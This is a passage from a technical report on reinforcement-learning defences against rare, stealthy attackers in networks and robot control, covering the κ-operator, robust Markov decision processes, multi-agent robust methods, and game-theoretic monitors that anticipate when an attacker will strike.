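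The paper proves that the number of walks stays bounded whatever threshold the nodes use, so the copying cannot flood the network. However, the proof relies on Pac-Man to remove surplus walks. The population level above which it guarantees a decline is inversely proportional to the probability that Pac-Man ends a walk, so an attacker that acts a thousandth as often raises this level at least a thousandfold. The actual number of walks may stay far below that level, but the system still carries more unnecessary copies when the attacker acts less often. With a threshold of 50 steps and a copying probability of 1, a rough calculation gives an equilibrium of about nine walks if Pac-Man ends every walk it receives, and about 23 if it ends one in 1,000.

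It is less certain that the walks will survive than that their number will stay bounded. For a simplified version of the method, in which each walk decides for itself when to copy, the paper proves that the walks are sure to die out if the threshold is too high and have some chance of surviving indefinitely if it is low enough. The proof covers only networks in which almost every node is connected to every other. Simulations of the full method support the same pattern, with extinction becoming very unlikely at low thresholds.

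The paper uses the surviving walks for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a machine-learning model, in which each node improves the model slightly using its own data. Under standard assumptions about the training problem, the training converges if the honest nodes can reach each other without going through Pac-Man. The result is slightly wrong because the surviving walks visit some nodes more and others less than they should. In the 100-node network, an attacker that ends every walk that reaches it removes only its own 1% of the data from the result. The bias can be worse in sparse networks, where nodes near the attacker contribute less.

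In the paper's main simulations, the number of walks stayed bounded over 2,000 steps before Pac-Man appeared and tens of thousands afterwards. Training succeeded on an artificial regression task and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A single walk without copying died long before training was complete. An earlier copying method, DECAFORK, produced almost identical training curves, so the advantage of Average Crossing is more its simplicity and its proofs than better results.

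Those simulations set the probability of ending a walk to 1, so they tested the most destructive version of the attack, not the stealthy one. The difference may not matter much for this defence, because an attacker that acts less often removes fewer walks and gives the nodes longer to replace them. Stealth gains the attacker little here, unlike with most of the other defences in this report, because this defence does not try to detect the attacker.

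Copying adds work, which some systems can handle and others can't. If the two-route sender sent every delivery by both routes, each delivery would cost 13, whereas using B alone costs 8 and avoids the relay. Copying protects only against loss. If a malicious node altered a computation and passed it on promptly, honest nodes would detect no unusual gap, and any copies they made later would contain the alteration.

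## Training a policy for attacks it has not seen

A sender cannot learn from attacks it has never experienced, so Klima and colleagues build the possibility of attack into the learning rule. At every step, the rule includes a fixed chance that the learner will lose control at the next step, so the learned policy accounts for attacks even if none happens during training.

### The κ-operator

Ordinary Q-learning values the next state as though the learner will certainly choose the next action. Klima and colleagues suppose that an adversary may take over with probability κ and choose the action with the lowest Q-value. The value of the next state becomes

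V(s′) = (1 − κ) max Q(s′, a′) + κ min Q(s′, a′)

This value takes the place of the maximum in the Q-learning update, and the rest of the rule stays the same. The researchers call this way of valuing the next state the κ-operator, and Q-learning that uses it Q(κ). With κ = 0 it is ordinary Q-learning. Rearranging the formula shows what κ does:

V(s′) = max Q − κ (max Q − min Q)

The operator lowers the value of a state by κ times the gap between the best and worst actions available there. If no action in a state can do much harm, the state keeps nearly all its value.

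The minimum runs over the learner's own actions, so the learner has to explore to get good estimates for its bad actions as well as its good ones. An agent that takes a random action 10% of the time will sometimes walk off a cliff without an attacker's help, and its estimates will then reflect what an attacker could do there. Nobody wants to explore like this on a live system, so the engineer needs a simulator or has to set the value of the worst action by hand. The method also can't represent an attack that the learner's own actions could not produce, such as altering packet contents when the controller only chooses routes.

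Klima and colleagues describe the method as model-free with respect to the environment and model-based with respect to the attack. The learner does not know how the system responds to its actions and finds out by trial and error. The engineer has to assume how often attacks happen and what the attacker wants. The general version of the operator allows other assumptions. It takes a set of possible controllers σ, each in charge with probability p(σ | s), and averages over them:

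V(s) = Σ p(σ | s) Σ σ(a | s) Q(s, a)

The outer sum is over the controllers and the inner sum is over the actions. A controller that picks every action equally often represents random faults, and one that picks the worst action represents an attacker.

In the basic version, each takeover lasts one step and is independent of earlier ones, which describes an on-off attacker poorly. With κ = 0.1, this assumption makes seven takeovers in a row a one-in-ten-million event, but the on-off relay described earlier sabotages seven deliveries in every burst. An engineer can allow for bursts by recording in the state who has control, which doubles the number of states.

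### Choosing a route with an assumed attack probability

To apply the operator to the two-route example, split each delivery into two steps. The sender first picks a route, which costs nothing in itself. The delivery then enters a state where the relay handles it either properly or as badly as possible. On route A, proper handling has a value of −5 and the worst has a value of −1,005. Suppose the values on route B are −8 and −10, because a sabotaged delivery there only needs a cheap resend. With no discounting, the two routes are worth

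A: −5(1 − κ) − 1,005κ = −5 − 1,000κ

B: −8(1 − κ) − 10κ = −8 − 2κ

| κ | Value of route A | Value of route B | Sender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −8 | A |
| 0.001 | −6 | −8.002 | A |
| 0.003 | −8 | −8.006 | A, barely |
| 0.01 | −15 | −8.02 | B |
| 0.1 | −105 | −8.2 | B |

The values are equal at κ = 3/998, or just above 0.003. If κ matches the relay's true attack rate of 0.001, the sender values route A at its true average of −6 and stays there. It reaches this estimate without suffering an attack and without the large swings of the plain Q-learner.

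Training with an accurate κ minimises average cost, but a sender that wants to avoid rare large losses has to set κ above the true rate. For single deliveries on route A, κ = 0.1 gives a figure of 105, which equals the average cost of the worst 1% of deliveries.

### Why learning converges

Suppose two learners have different Q-values for the same task, and no entry differs by more than d. In any state, their maximum values differ by at most d, and so do their minimum values. If each learner averages its maximum and minimum with weights 1 − κ and κ, the two averages differ by at most (1 − κ)d + κd = d. The update multiplies the value of the next state by the discount factor γ, so after a full round of exact updates the largest difference is at most γd. With γ below 1, repeated updates shrink the difference towards zero whatever the starting values, so learning can settle at only one set of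 Q-values.

For example, if one learner has values of −5 and −1,005 in some state and the other has −7 and −1,000, the largest difference between corresponding values is 5. With κ = 0.1, the first learner's value for the state is −105 and the second's is −106.3, a difference of only 1.3.

Real updates use random samples instead of exact averages, so the proof by Klima and colleagues also needs the usual conditions for Q-learning. States and actions must be finite, rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink, but not too quickly. If κ stays fixed, the Q-values converge to the best values for a learner that loses control with probability κ. If κ falls to zero during training, they converge to those of ordinary Q-learning. The proof for a fixed κ requires γ below 1, but the experiments use γ = 1. Similar proofs often work without discounting when every episode is sure to end.

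### Experiments on two grid tasks

Klima and colleagues tested the operator on cliff walking, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each move carries a penalty of 1, while falling carries a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start. Their other task was puddle world, in which two agents steer one robot across a six-by-six grid. One agent moves it up or down and the other moves it left or right. Stepping into a puddle also carries a penalty of 100 and returns the robot to the start.

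For two agents, the operator assumes that an attacker controls at most one of them at a time:

V(s) = (1 − κ) max max Q + (κ/2) min₁ max₂ Q + (κ/2) min₂ max₁ Q

The subscript on each minimum or maximum shows which agent's action it covers. The paper describes the attacker as moving last, but in this formula the healthy agent chooses its action after the attacker does. This order is optimistic for a stealth attack, because the healthy agent may not notice the takeover in time to respond.

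In puddle world, ordinary Q-learning found a six-step path. With κ = 0.01, Q(κ) found another six-step path that stayed further from the puddles, and with κ = 0.1 it found an eight-step path that stayed further away still. By a rough calculation, being at a spot where one agent could steer the robot into a puddle lowers the expected return by up to κ/2 × 100, which is 5 at κ = 0.1 and 0.5 at κ = 0.01. Two extra moves lower the return by 2, so avoiding one such spot justifies the detour at the higher κ but not at the lower one. Even a tiny κ can favour the safer of two equally long paths, because choosing it requires no extra moves.

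In the main test, each method trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks and then ran for 50,000 trials in which an attacker took over with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2 in each state. The researchers set κ to the true probability each time. In puddle world, Q(κ) did best over the whole range. In cliff walking, the κ methods did about as well as the best alternatives in parts of the range. The researchers attribute this to the small number of safe paths.

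One of the alternatives was Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values the next state by averaging over the actions the learner would take, including random exploratory ones. A learner that explores 10% of the time therefore already allows for random mistakes, which probably explains why Expected SARSA was hard to beat. In a separate test with 10% attacks during training, the κ methods did clearly better than Expected SARSA over the first 100 episodes and at least as well over 100,000.

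There was little to gain at the rarest attack rate, because a takeover on one step in 1,000 adds at most about 0.6 to the average cost of a six-step path (6 × 0.001 × 100).

The researchers also fixed κ at 0.1 while the true probability varied from 0.025 to 0.2. The κ methods still outperformed the others in most cases, so κ does not have to be exact. However, the true rate was always between a quarter of the assumed rate and twice that rate. An engineer's guess at a stealth attacker's rate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

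### Costly places and suspect nodes

A single κ for all states is most useful when the controller can observe which situations are dangerous. Suppose one delivery in 100 is valuable, and sabotage carries a penalty of 1,000 on those and 10 on the rest. With κ = 0.01, the sender values route A at −15 for a valuable delivery and −5.1 for an ordinary one. It therefore sends the valuable deliveries by B and the rest by A, for an average penalty of about 5.03. If it used A for everything and the relay attacked one delivery in 1,000, always a valuable one, the average penalty would be 6.

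But the same κ can't steer the sender away from a suspicious relay. Suppose route C has an honest relay, costs 5.5, and would also lose 1,000 if someone took over the relay. Route A is worth −5 − 1,000κ and route C is worth −5.5 − 1,000κ, so the sender prefers A however large κ is. This is because the operator weights the loss from a takeover by the same κ on every route, as if a takeover were equally likely everywhere.

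The sender needs a different probability for each state to prefer the honest relay. With 0.001 on A and 0.00001 on C, the routes are worth −6 and −5.51 respectively, so the sender chooses C. The general operator allows state-specific probabilities through p(σ | s), but Klima and colleagues used one probability for all states in their algorithms and experiments.

If the sender thinks a relay has a 10% chance of being compromised, and a compromised relay attacks one delivery in 1,000, the probability for that state is 0.0001. As before, the 10% has to come from information such as who operates the relay, when it joined the network, or whether its software has a known flaw, rather than from performance records.

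### Setting κ

Attack rates and κ often have different units. An attack rate may be per delivery, while κ applies to each step the controller takes. If an attack hits one delivery in 1,000 and each delivery takes ten steps, κ should be about 0.0001. A value that seems modest for one step may be extreme over a long task. With κ = 0.1, the policy is trained for an average of 15 takeovers in a 150-step episode.

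The average attack rate may also be too low a value for κ, because an attacker that targets only the most valuable 1% of deliveries attacks them at 100 times that rate.

A record of past failures puts an upper limit on the attack rate. If attacks show up as failures and 2.1% of deliveries fail, the attack rate can't be much above 0.021, even if every failure is an attack. In the two-route example, the plausible range runs from almost zero to about 0.021 and the sender's decision changes at 0.003, so the engineer only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below 0.003. In a larger system, training policies with several values of κ shows where the behaviour changes. In puddle world, the policy switched from a six-step path to an eight-step path between κ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1.

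A sender that leaves route A unnecessarily incurs an extra penalty of 3 per delivery, however high its κ. If it stays, its penalty rises by 1 for every 0.001 added to the true attack rate. This favours caution, but only because a safe alternative exists and its extra penalty is moderate.

Without such an alternative, a high κ can stop the controller from learning the task at all. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained simulated robots against an adversary that took control with a set probability. They tried probabilities from 0.01 to 0.2, and those between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best for a hopping robot. On a pole-balancing task, training with the adversary did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the robot to learn to balance, or that settings chosen for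 the hopping robot did not suit the pole. The tests on the hopping robot changed its weight and included no attacks, so the best probability there is not an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) tests, in a small coordination game, policies trained to withstand changes in how the system responds. The engineer chooses a radius that limits how large a change the training prepares for. Under normal conditions, policies trained without this protection had an average return of 0.366, and those trained with it had about 0.33 to 0.35. Under a large change, training with a radius of 0.1 raised the return from 0.037 to 0.214, and doubling the radius raised it only to 0.254. Based on these figures, the protection would raise the average return if changes of that size occurred in more than roughly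 8% to 17% of cases. The results come from only three training runs per setting.

Researchers often choose the radius by trial and error. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) recommends a moderate range in which further increases stop helping. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised the radius until normal performance collapsed, then adjusted a second setting to compensate. These procedures find the most protection a system can tolerate, which may be far more than a rare attacker justifies.

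Pessimism can also interfere with learning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised learner that maximises its expected reward under the worst of many possible models of the world. One number controls how many models it considers. Such a learner has little reason to explore, because anything unfamiliar might be disastrous. Q(κ) partly avoids this problem because it keeps exploring at random whatever the value of κ.

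### Related methods and their assumptions

Other training methods also prepare for attacks or faults but ask the engineer for different information.

| Method | What the engineer must choose | What an attack can do | Are attacks simulated in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ-operator, pessimistic Q-learning | A weight for the worst action | Take the controller's worst action | No |
| Contaminated transitions | The probability of a disturbance | Move the system to any state | No |
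| Action-robust training | The probability of a takeover, or the size of a disturbance | Replace or alter an action | Usually |
| RoM-Q | The number of compromised agents | Choose the most damaging agents and actions | No |
| Mutual-information regularisation | A penalty weight | Control an unknown set of agents | No |

Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning is the closest method to the κ-operator, as it also mixes the best and worst Q-values of the next state. Klima and colleagues say Q(κ) is comparable to it, but present the κ-operator as more general because it can represent random faults and attackers with other aims.

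A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains all the probabilities the engineer considers plausible. The controller plans for the worst of them. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an engineer could set the radius (the size of the uncertainty set) separately for each transition, depending on how often that transition has appeared in the data. This would make the controller more cautious about nodes with short records, but a compromised node with a long record would look safe.

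A common uncertainty set is R-contamination, in which an adversary can change a transition arbitrarily with a small probability R. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for systems that face adversarial attacks, among other disturbances. The value of the next state is then

(1 − R) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + R min V

where the minimum runs over every state in the system. This looks like the κ-operator, but it leads to very different behaviour. The last term is the same whichever action the controller takes, so it has no effect on which action is best. The only effect left is the factor (1 − R) on future value. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) therefore proves that the best policy is the same as in an ordinary problem with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − R). Preparing for this attack only makes the controller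 more short-sighted.

In the two-route example, the adversary could impose the loss of 1,005 on either route. Route A would be worth −5(1 − R) − 1,005R and route B −8(1 − R) − 1,005R, so the sender would stay on A for any R below 1. The κ-operator makes the sender leave A because it accounts for how little damage an attacker on route B can do. To get the same result from contaminated transitions, the engineer has to limit which states an attack can reach from each route.

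Another way to build an uncertainty set is to allow any transition probabilities whose relative entropy from the normal ones is within a set limit. These probabilities can't make an outcome possible if it is impossible in the normal model, because the relative entropy would be infinite. If the clean data include no loss of 1,000, the controller will not account for one, however large the limit is.

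Action-robust training is much closer to the κ-operator. Tessler and colleagues assume, as Klima and colleagues do, that the worst possible action replaces the chosen one with a fixed probability. They prove that this is a special case of a robust Markov decision process and that the controller does not need to randomise its actions. Their other version adds a limited disturbance to every action. A rare stealth attack resembles the first version, which they compare to a sudden push on a robot, more than the second, which they compare to an error in the robot's weight.

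The robot experiments used one neural network as the controller and another as the adversary. In one variant, the adversary affected only the value estimates, while the controller alone chose the actions during training. In the takeover version, the improvement depended on the adversary also acting during training. This suggests that imagined attacks may not be enough to train a large neural network, though the test measured robustness to changed conditions, not to rare attacks.

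Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, start from the same weighted average of best and worst values and work out how much training it needs. Their algorithm trains in a simulator and deliberately takes adversarial actions with the assumed probability. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, it gets within ε of the best robust policy after a number of episodes of the order of

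SAH³ / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, when ε is small. This is the same order as for ordinary learning with no adversary. The assumed probability does not appear in the expression, so preparing for rarer attacks does not require more training. In their experiments, the algorithm converged much faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. It also keeps a high and a low estimate of the policy's value under attack, and the gap between them limits how far the policy can be from the best one. An operator could use this gap to decide when to stop training, but it is valid only for the attack probability used in training.

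### Teams of agents

In a team, the attacker can also choose which agent to compromise. The two-agent κ formula assumes that each agent is equally likely to be attacked, but a real attacker would look for the one whose failure does the most damage. *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries* (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021) presents RoM-Q, an algorithm designed for such an attacker. After every step, it goes through each possible group of compromised agents, computes the best response of the others, and updates its values for the worst group.

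The engineer chooses an assumed number of compromised agents instead of an attack probability. The amount of computation grows quickly with that number. For a team of ten, each learning step has to check 10 possible groups of compromised agents if the number is one, and 120 if it is three.

Nisioti and colleagues tested RoM-Q on two computers that share tasks. Each can hold three tasks, and exceeding that limit incurs a penalty of 100. No attacks occurred during training. Ordinary Q-learning kept both computers nearly full because processing tasks also carried a penalty, so an attacker could easily overload them. RoM-Q processed tasks early and kept some capacity free. It earned the highest reward against every attacker tested, but slightly less than Q-learning without an attack.

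However, ordinary Q-learning's performance dropped sharply only when attacks occurred on more than 10% of steps. RoM-Q plans as though an attack is always under way. In the two-route example, it would compare a loss of 1,005 with a loss of 10 and always choose route B. That may be too cautious against an attacker that acts once in 1,000 steps.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) avoids listing possible attackers. Its method, MIR3, reduces how much agents' actions depend on what they have observed. Mutual information measures this dependence. It is zero if an agent acts the same way whatever it sees, and higher if its actions follow its observations closely. MIR3 subtracts a penalty from the reward:

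reward − λ × (mutual information between past observations and actions)

The reasoning is that a compromised agent harms the team partly by misleading the others, and agents that react less are harder to mislead. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this objective is a lower bound on a combined measure of performance with and without an attack.

In six StarCraft II battles, teams trained with MIR3 withstood a compromised member better than teams trained with RoM-Q and three other robust methods. The attacker learned a separate strategy against each policy after that policy had finished training. MIR3 took 3% to 17% longer to train than the ordinary methods it builds on. In a test with ten small robots that had to gather in one place, MIR3 scored about 14% higher than the best alternative.

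The penalty weight λ must be chosen carefully. In one of the battles, values up to 0.0005 improved robustness without harming normal play, but higher values ruined both robustness and normal play because the agents could no longer use their observations. According to the paper, methods that train against specific attackers may do better when there are only a few possible threats.

In these tests, the attacker controlled the compromised agent for the whole episode. Teammates that ignore a stealth attacker also lose its help while it behaves normally. MIR3's normal performance suggests that this loss can be small, but the tests did not measure what happens when an agent switches between helping and sabotaging.

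### Research in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has mostly extended these methods and measured how much data they need. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) covers controllers that run indefinitely and maximise average reward per step, which suits a network better than short episodes. Its results include contaminated transitions, and halving the allowed error takes about four times as much data. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) finds that robust learning with uncertainty sets based on relative entropy needs no more data, in order of magnitude, than ordinary learning if the radius is small enough. With γ = 0.9, the radius has to be below 0.01, and lower still if some normal transitions have a probability below 0.01.

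Contaminated transitions remain in use despite their limits. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) showed that Q-learning with them needs no extra memory and converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on that algorithm and assumes that the engineer knows R. Faster learning does not remove the main obstacle, which is that the rate of a stealth attack is hard to know.

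*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) uses an idea similar to κ in a medical application. Each month, an adversary proposes one of 32 models of how a simulated patient will respond. The proposal takes effect with probability ρ, and otherwise the simulator picks a model at random. The adversary chooses before it sees that month's treatment and never learns whether its choice took effect.

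Much of the work on robots and other systems with continuous actions assumes frequent disturbances. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a policy against an adversary that can alter every action by a limited amount. This approach fits a motor that is slightly out of adjustment better than a relay that forwards 999 packets and drops the next.

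*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the guarantees of three approaches. Robust Q-learning gives exact worst-case guarantees for small problems but needs an explicit uncertainty set. Training against a learned adversary works for continuous control but offers no formal guarantee. Entropy regularisation rewards the controller for keeping its actions varied. It gives some protection with almost no extra computation, but the same setting controls both the variety and the amount of protection. Varied actions can also be less safe, as in the two-route example, where they would send some valuable deliveries through the compromised relay.

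All these methods assume that nobody tampers with training. If agents learn by exchanging estimates, a compromised one can send false values and corrupt the policy before anyone uses it. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that earlier defences guarantee only that learning ends up near the correct result, which still allows an attacker to do substantial damage. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that converges to the correct values despite attacks on the communication links between agents. The algorithm protects the exchange of estimates during training, but the policy still needs something like κ to prepare for a takeover once it is in use.

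## Training against an attacker that reacts to the monitor

Training with an assumed attack probability treats each takeover as an independent random event. A real attacker may instead watch the monitor and wait until an attack would do a lot of harm and is unlikely to be noticed. Its attack rate then varies with the situation, so a single average rate can be badly wrong.

Suppose, as before, that one delivery in 100 is valuable and that sabotaging one of those on route A costs 1,000. After any failure on A, the sender inspects the next 50 deliveries closely enough to catch the relay if it attacks. With ordinary failures at 2%, the sender waits 50 deliveries on average for a failure and then inspects 50, so it spends about half its time inspecting. The relay attacks only valuable deliveries that the sender isn't inspecting. If its overall attack rate is still one in 1,000, it attacks 20%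 of them.

A sender trained with κ = 0.001, the true average attack rate, sends everything by A, at a cost of about 6 per delivery. The sender trained with κ = 0.01 sends every valuable delivery by B, which gave the earlier figure of 5.03. A sender that takes the monitor's state into account can send valuable deliveries by A during inspections and by B between them, at a cost of about 5.015. This is only slightly lower than with κ = 0.01, but the sender no longer has to guess an attack rate and only needs to know when the relay can safely attack.

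### The monitor's state as part of the game

A stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, extends the Markov decision process to two players whose choices together determine what happens next. Here the players are the controller and the attacker. The designer makes the monitor's mode m (such as "normal", "one anomaly so far" or "on alert") part of the game's state, alongside the state s of the system itself. If the attacker sees the controller's action a and can replace it with another action b, the value of a state to the controller is

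V(s, m) = max over a of min over b of { R(s, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) V(s′, m′) }

where m′ is the monitor's next mode, which depends on m, a and s′. The attacker can leave the action alone by choosing b = a.

The κ-operator gives the attacker's choice a fixed weight. In the game, the attacker may attack at every step, but an attack that puts the monitor on alert can lead to a state that is better for the controller. The attacker holds back when it would lose more from reaching that state than it would gain from the attack. Solving the game therefore determines the attack rate, so the engineer doesn't have to supply it.

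### Combining the task and the monitor in one objective

*Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, applies such a game to a robot whose movement commands an attacker can replace. The attacker knows the robot's position, the controller's strategy and the monitor's rule, and aims to stop the robot from completing its task while staying undetected.

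Bozkurt and colleagues write the aims of both sides in linear temporal logic, a notation for requirements on a whole sequence of events. In this notation □ means "always", ◇ "eventually" and ○ "at the next step", while ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or". One of their tasks is a patrol:

task = □◇b ∧ □◇c ∧ ◇□d

The first part, □◇b, requires the robot to keep returning to b forever. The second part requires the same for c. The last part requires the robot to eventually enter a safe region d and never leave.

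The controller wins if the robot completes the task or the monitor detects the attacker:

win = task ∨ detection

The attacker has to prevent both.

An alarm alone can't count as detection, because random errors eventually set off any rule of this kind. Bozkurt and colleagues give the example of a robot that strays on 10% of its moves and a monitor that raises an alarm if it strays more than once in four. Without any attacker, the first alarm comes after 47 moves on average, and a controller could win simply by waiting for it. In their design, an alarm therefore only starts a short period of high alert, and the monitor has to observe an attack during that period. The rule in their experiments is

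detection = ◇( anomaly ∧ ○( anomaly ∧ ○◇≤¹( attack ∧ ○◇ attack ) ) )

An anomaly is a move that the controller's command should not have produced. Two anomalies in a row put the monitor on high alert for the next two steps, and it detects any attack during those steps.

The formula requires another attack after the detected one because an attack may push the robot somewhere it can't recover from before the monitor detects the attack. Under this rule the attacker can make one attack during high alert and still win if the task fails, but it loses if it ever attacks again. The effect is the same as removing the attacker once the monitor has caught it.

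Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that this objective gives the controller an incentive to provoke false alarms, for example by steering the robot to places where it often strays. The controller is safer during high alert, and the objective doesn't penalize inspections. (The sender in the opening example has the same incentive, since each inspection lets it use the cheaper route for valuable deliveries.) They reduce the problem by discounting future rewards more heavily, which makes waiting for an alarm less attractive. Penalizing inspections would be more direct, but a win-or-lose objective can't include such a penalty.

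### Learning to win without a model

Reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards, while the objective is only true or false. Bozkurt and colleagues convert one into the other as follows:

1. Translate the formula for "win" into an automaton, a simple machine that reads what happens at each step and records how far the task has progressed and what mode the monitor is in.
2. Combine each position of the robot with each state of the automaton to get the states of the game.
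3. Give a reward of 1 − g whenever the automaton is in a state that a winning run must keep visiting, and multiply all later rewards by g, a number just below 1.
4. Learn Q-values by minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning that values the next state at its highest Q-value if the controller moves next and at its lowest if the attacker does.
5. In use, take the controller's action with the highest Q-value.

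If the run keeps visiting the winning states forever, the rewards add up to (1 − g)(1 + g + g² + …) = 1. If the visits stop, the total is close to zero when g is close to 1. The average total is then close to the probability that the controller wins.

For formulas that give an automaton with a single acceptance condition, the method provably converges to an optimal strategy if the discount factor is close enough to 1. For other formulas, it guarantees only a lower bound on the probability of winning. A complicated task can produce an enormous automaton, but adding the monitor's rule enlarges the game only in proportion to the size of the rule's automaton.

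The method is model-free, but it still needs a lot of data. Training used 512,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or about half a billion steps, on a grid of 63 cells. That much training is only practical in a simulator.

### The longer, safer path

In both case studies, a robot moves north, south, east or west on a seven-by-nine grid. It goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. At this noise level, two anomalies in a row occur about once every 30 moves even without an attacker.

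In the patrol task, the learned strategy takes a much longer path between b and c than it could, even though only one cell lies between them and that cell and all its neighbours are in the safe region. From that cell, the attacker could send the robot east twice in a row and get it out of the safe region with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The alert would begin only after the second push. A robot that patrolled forever by the short path would leave the safe region repeatedly.

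The attacker's learned strategy also depends on the monitor. Before any anomaly has occurred, the attacker does nothing in three of the first four cells on the robot's most likely path. Bozkurt and colleagues explain that an anomaly there would achieve little, so the attacker saves its two free pushes for where they can do harm.

In the other task, the robot has to visit four places in order while avoiding a danger zone. On one stretch it can keep at most two cells between itself and the zone, so three pushes in a row have a 0.8³, or about 0.51, probability of moving it into the zone. The alarm goes off after the second push and the monitor detects the third, but by then the robot is in the zone and the task has failed. During high alert, the attacker acts in only five cells of the grid. In one, it has a last chance to keep the robot from its goal. The other four are next to the danger zone,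 where a single successful push is worth being caught for.

A learner trained with κ = 0.01 would give three takeovers in a row a one-in-a-million chance, so it would estimate little danger two cells from the zone. In the game, however, the attacker will take over three times in a row whenever that helps it.

However, the monitor in these studies has almost no memory, so it is poor at detecting slow attacks. An attack that turns the robot sideways produces an anomaly 90% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary move. If the attacker attacked at random on 1% of moves, the average time between alarms would fall only from 30 moves to about 28. A monitor that counted all anomalies could detect the same attacker after about 35,000 moves, by the sample-size formula. The studies also don't compare the learned strategies with those of an ordinary learner, so they don't measure how much protection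 the longer path provides.

### What the engineer has to know

The engineer must know the monitor's rule exactly, because the automaton contains it. If the operator later changes the rule, the controller has to train again. The engineer also has to know the form of the attack. In this case the attacker replaces commands but can't falsify sensor readings, so both sides always know where the robot is. The learner must be able to identify which moves are anomalies and, during training, which actions the attacker has replaced. Finally, the method assumes that the monitor never misses an attack during high alert, but few real inspections are likely to be that reliable.

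In return, the engineer doesn't need the transition probabilities, a map of the grid, the attack rate or a limit on the number of attacks.

### How hard the game is to solve

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works out when a defender can compute the best policy efficiently. The attacker can change the system's state or the controller's observations, actions or rewards, within limits set by the need to avoid suspicion. Once the controller's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the worst attack on that policy is easy to compute. A defender can use the same calculation to find out how much damage an attack could do.

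Finding the best policy is harder. If the attacker can falsify observations, even getting close to the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If the controller always sees the true state, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, under mild conditions on the rewards. For tasks of fixed length, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, judging each of the controller's actions by its result after the attacker's best response. The controller gains nothing by randomising, because the attacker sees the action before responding.

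McMahan and colleagues demonstrate this on a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava and two unmonitored corners where attacks can happen. One of the shortest paths earns 3 points but goes through an unmonitored corner, where an attacker that replaces actions can reduce the score to −160. The computed defence takes a path between the two corners and still earns 3. It loses no points only because this safe path is equally short.

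Bozkurt and colleagues' robot belongs to the easy class because it always sees its true position. But the problem grows with the monitor's memory, and detecting rare attacks takes a long memory. The two-anomaly rule needs only a handful of modes. The single count in the two-route example must track both deliveries so far (up to 212,000) and failures (up to 4,346), which gives about 900 million combinations for every state of the system. A CUSUM monitor is much easier to include because it stores one number. With the threshold of 3.4 used earlier, rounding that number to the nearest 0.001 leaves about 3,400 modes.

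### Detecting false traffic data

Many defenders don't know whether an attack is under way. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) models this as a game with three states: no intrusion, an intrusion in progress, and game over. The defender sees only alerts and decides when to take defensive action, while the attacker sees everything and decides when to start and stop. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender intervenes at random times and the attacker makes progress in between. Even an attacker that knows the defender's full strategy can't predict the next intervention. The attacker therefore lacks an advantage it has in the robot studies, where it can always tell how close the monitor is to an alert.

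In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) train a detector for navigation apps that rely on data from drivers' phones. An attacker can make a clear road look congested, so that the app sends drivers elsewhere and causes real congestion. The paper models this as a game in which the attacker can add false delays to the reported travel time of any road at every step. The detector receives only the reported times from the last few steps and decides whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, while a false one adds a fixed penalty. The detector is trained to minimise total travel time plus these penalties.

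There is no limit on the size of the false delays. Eghtesad and colleagues argue that none is necessary because larger delays are easier to detect, so the attacker will restrain itself.

A detector trained against one attacker may fail against another, so a procedure called policy-space response oracles builds a collection of each. It starts with an attacker that never attacks and a detector that never raises an alarm. In each round, it finds the best random mixture of the attackers and of the detectors collected so far. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the mixture of detectors and a new detector against the mixture of attackers, and adds both to the collections. When new members no longer improve on the mixtures, the game is near an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

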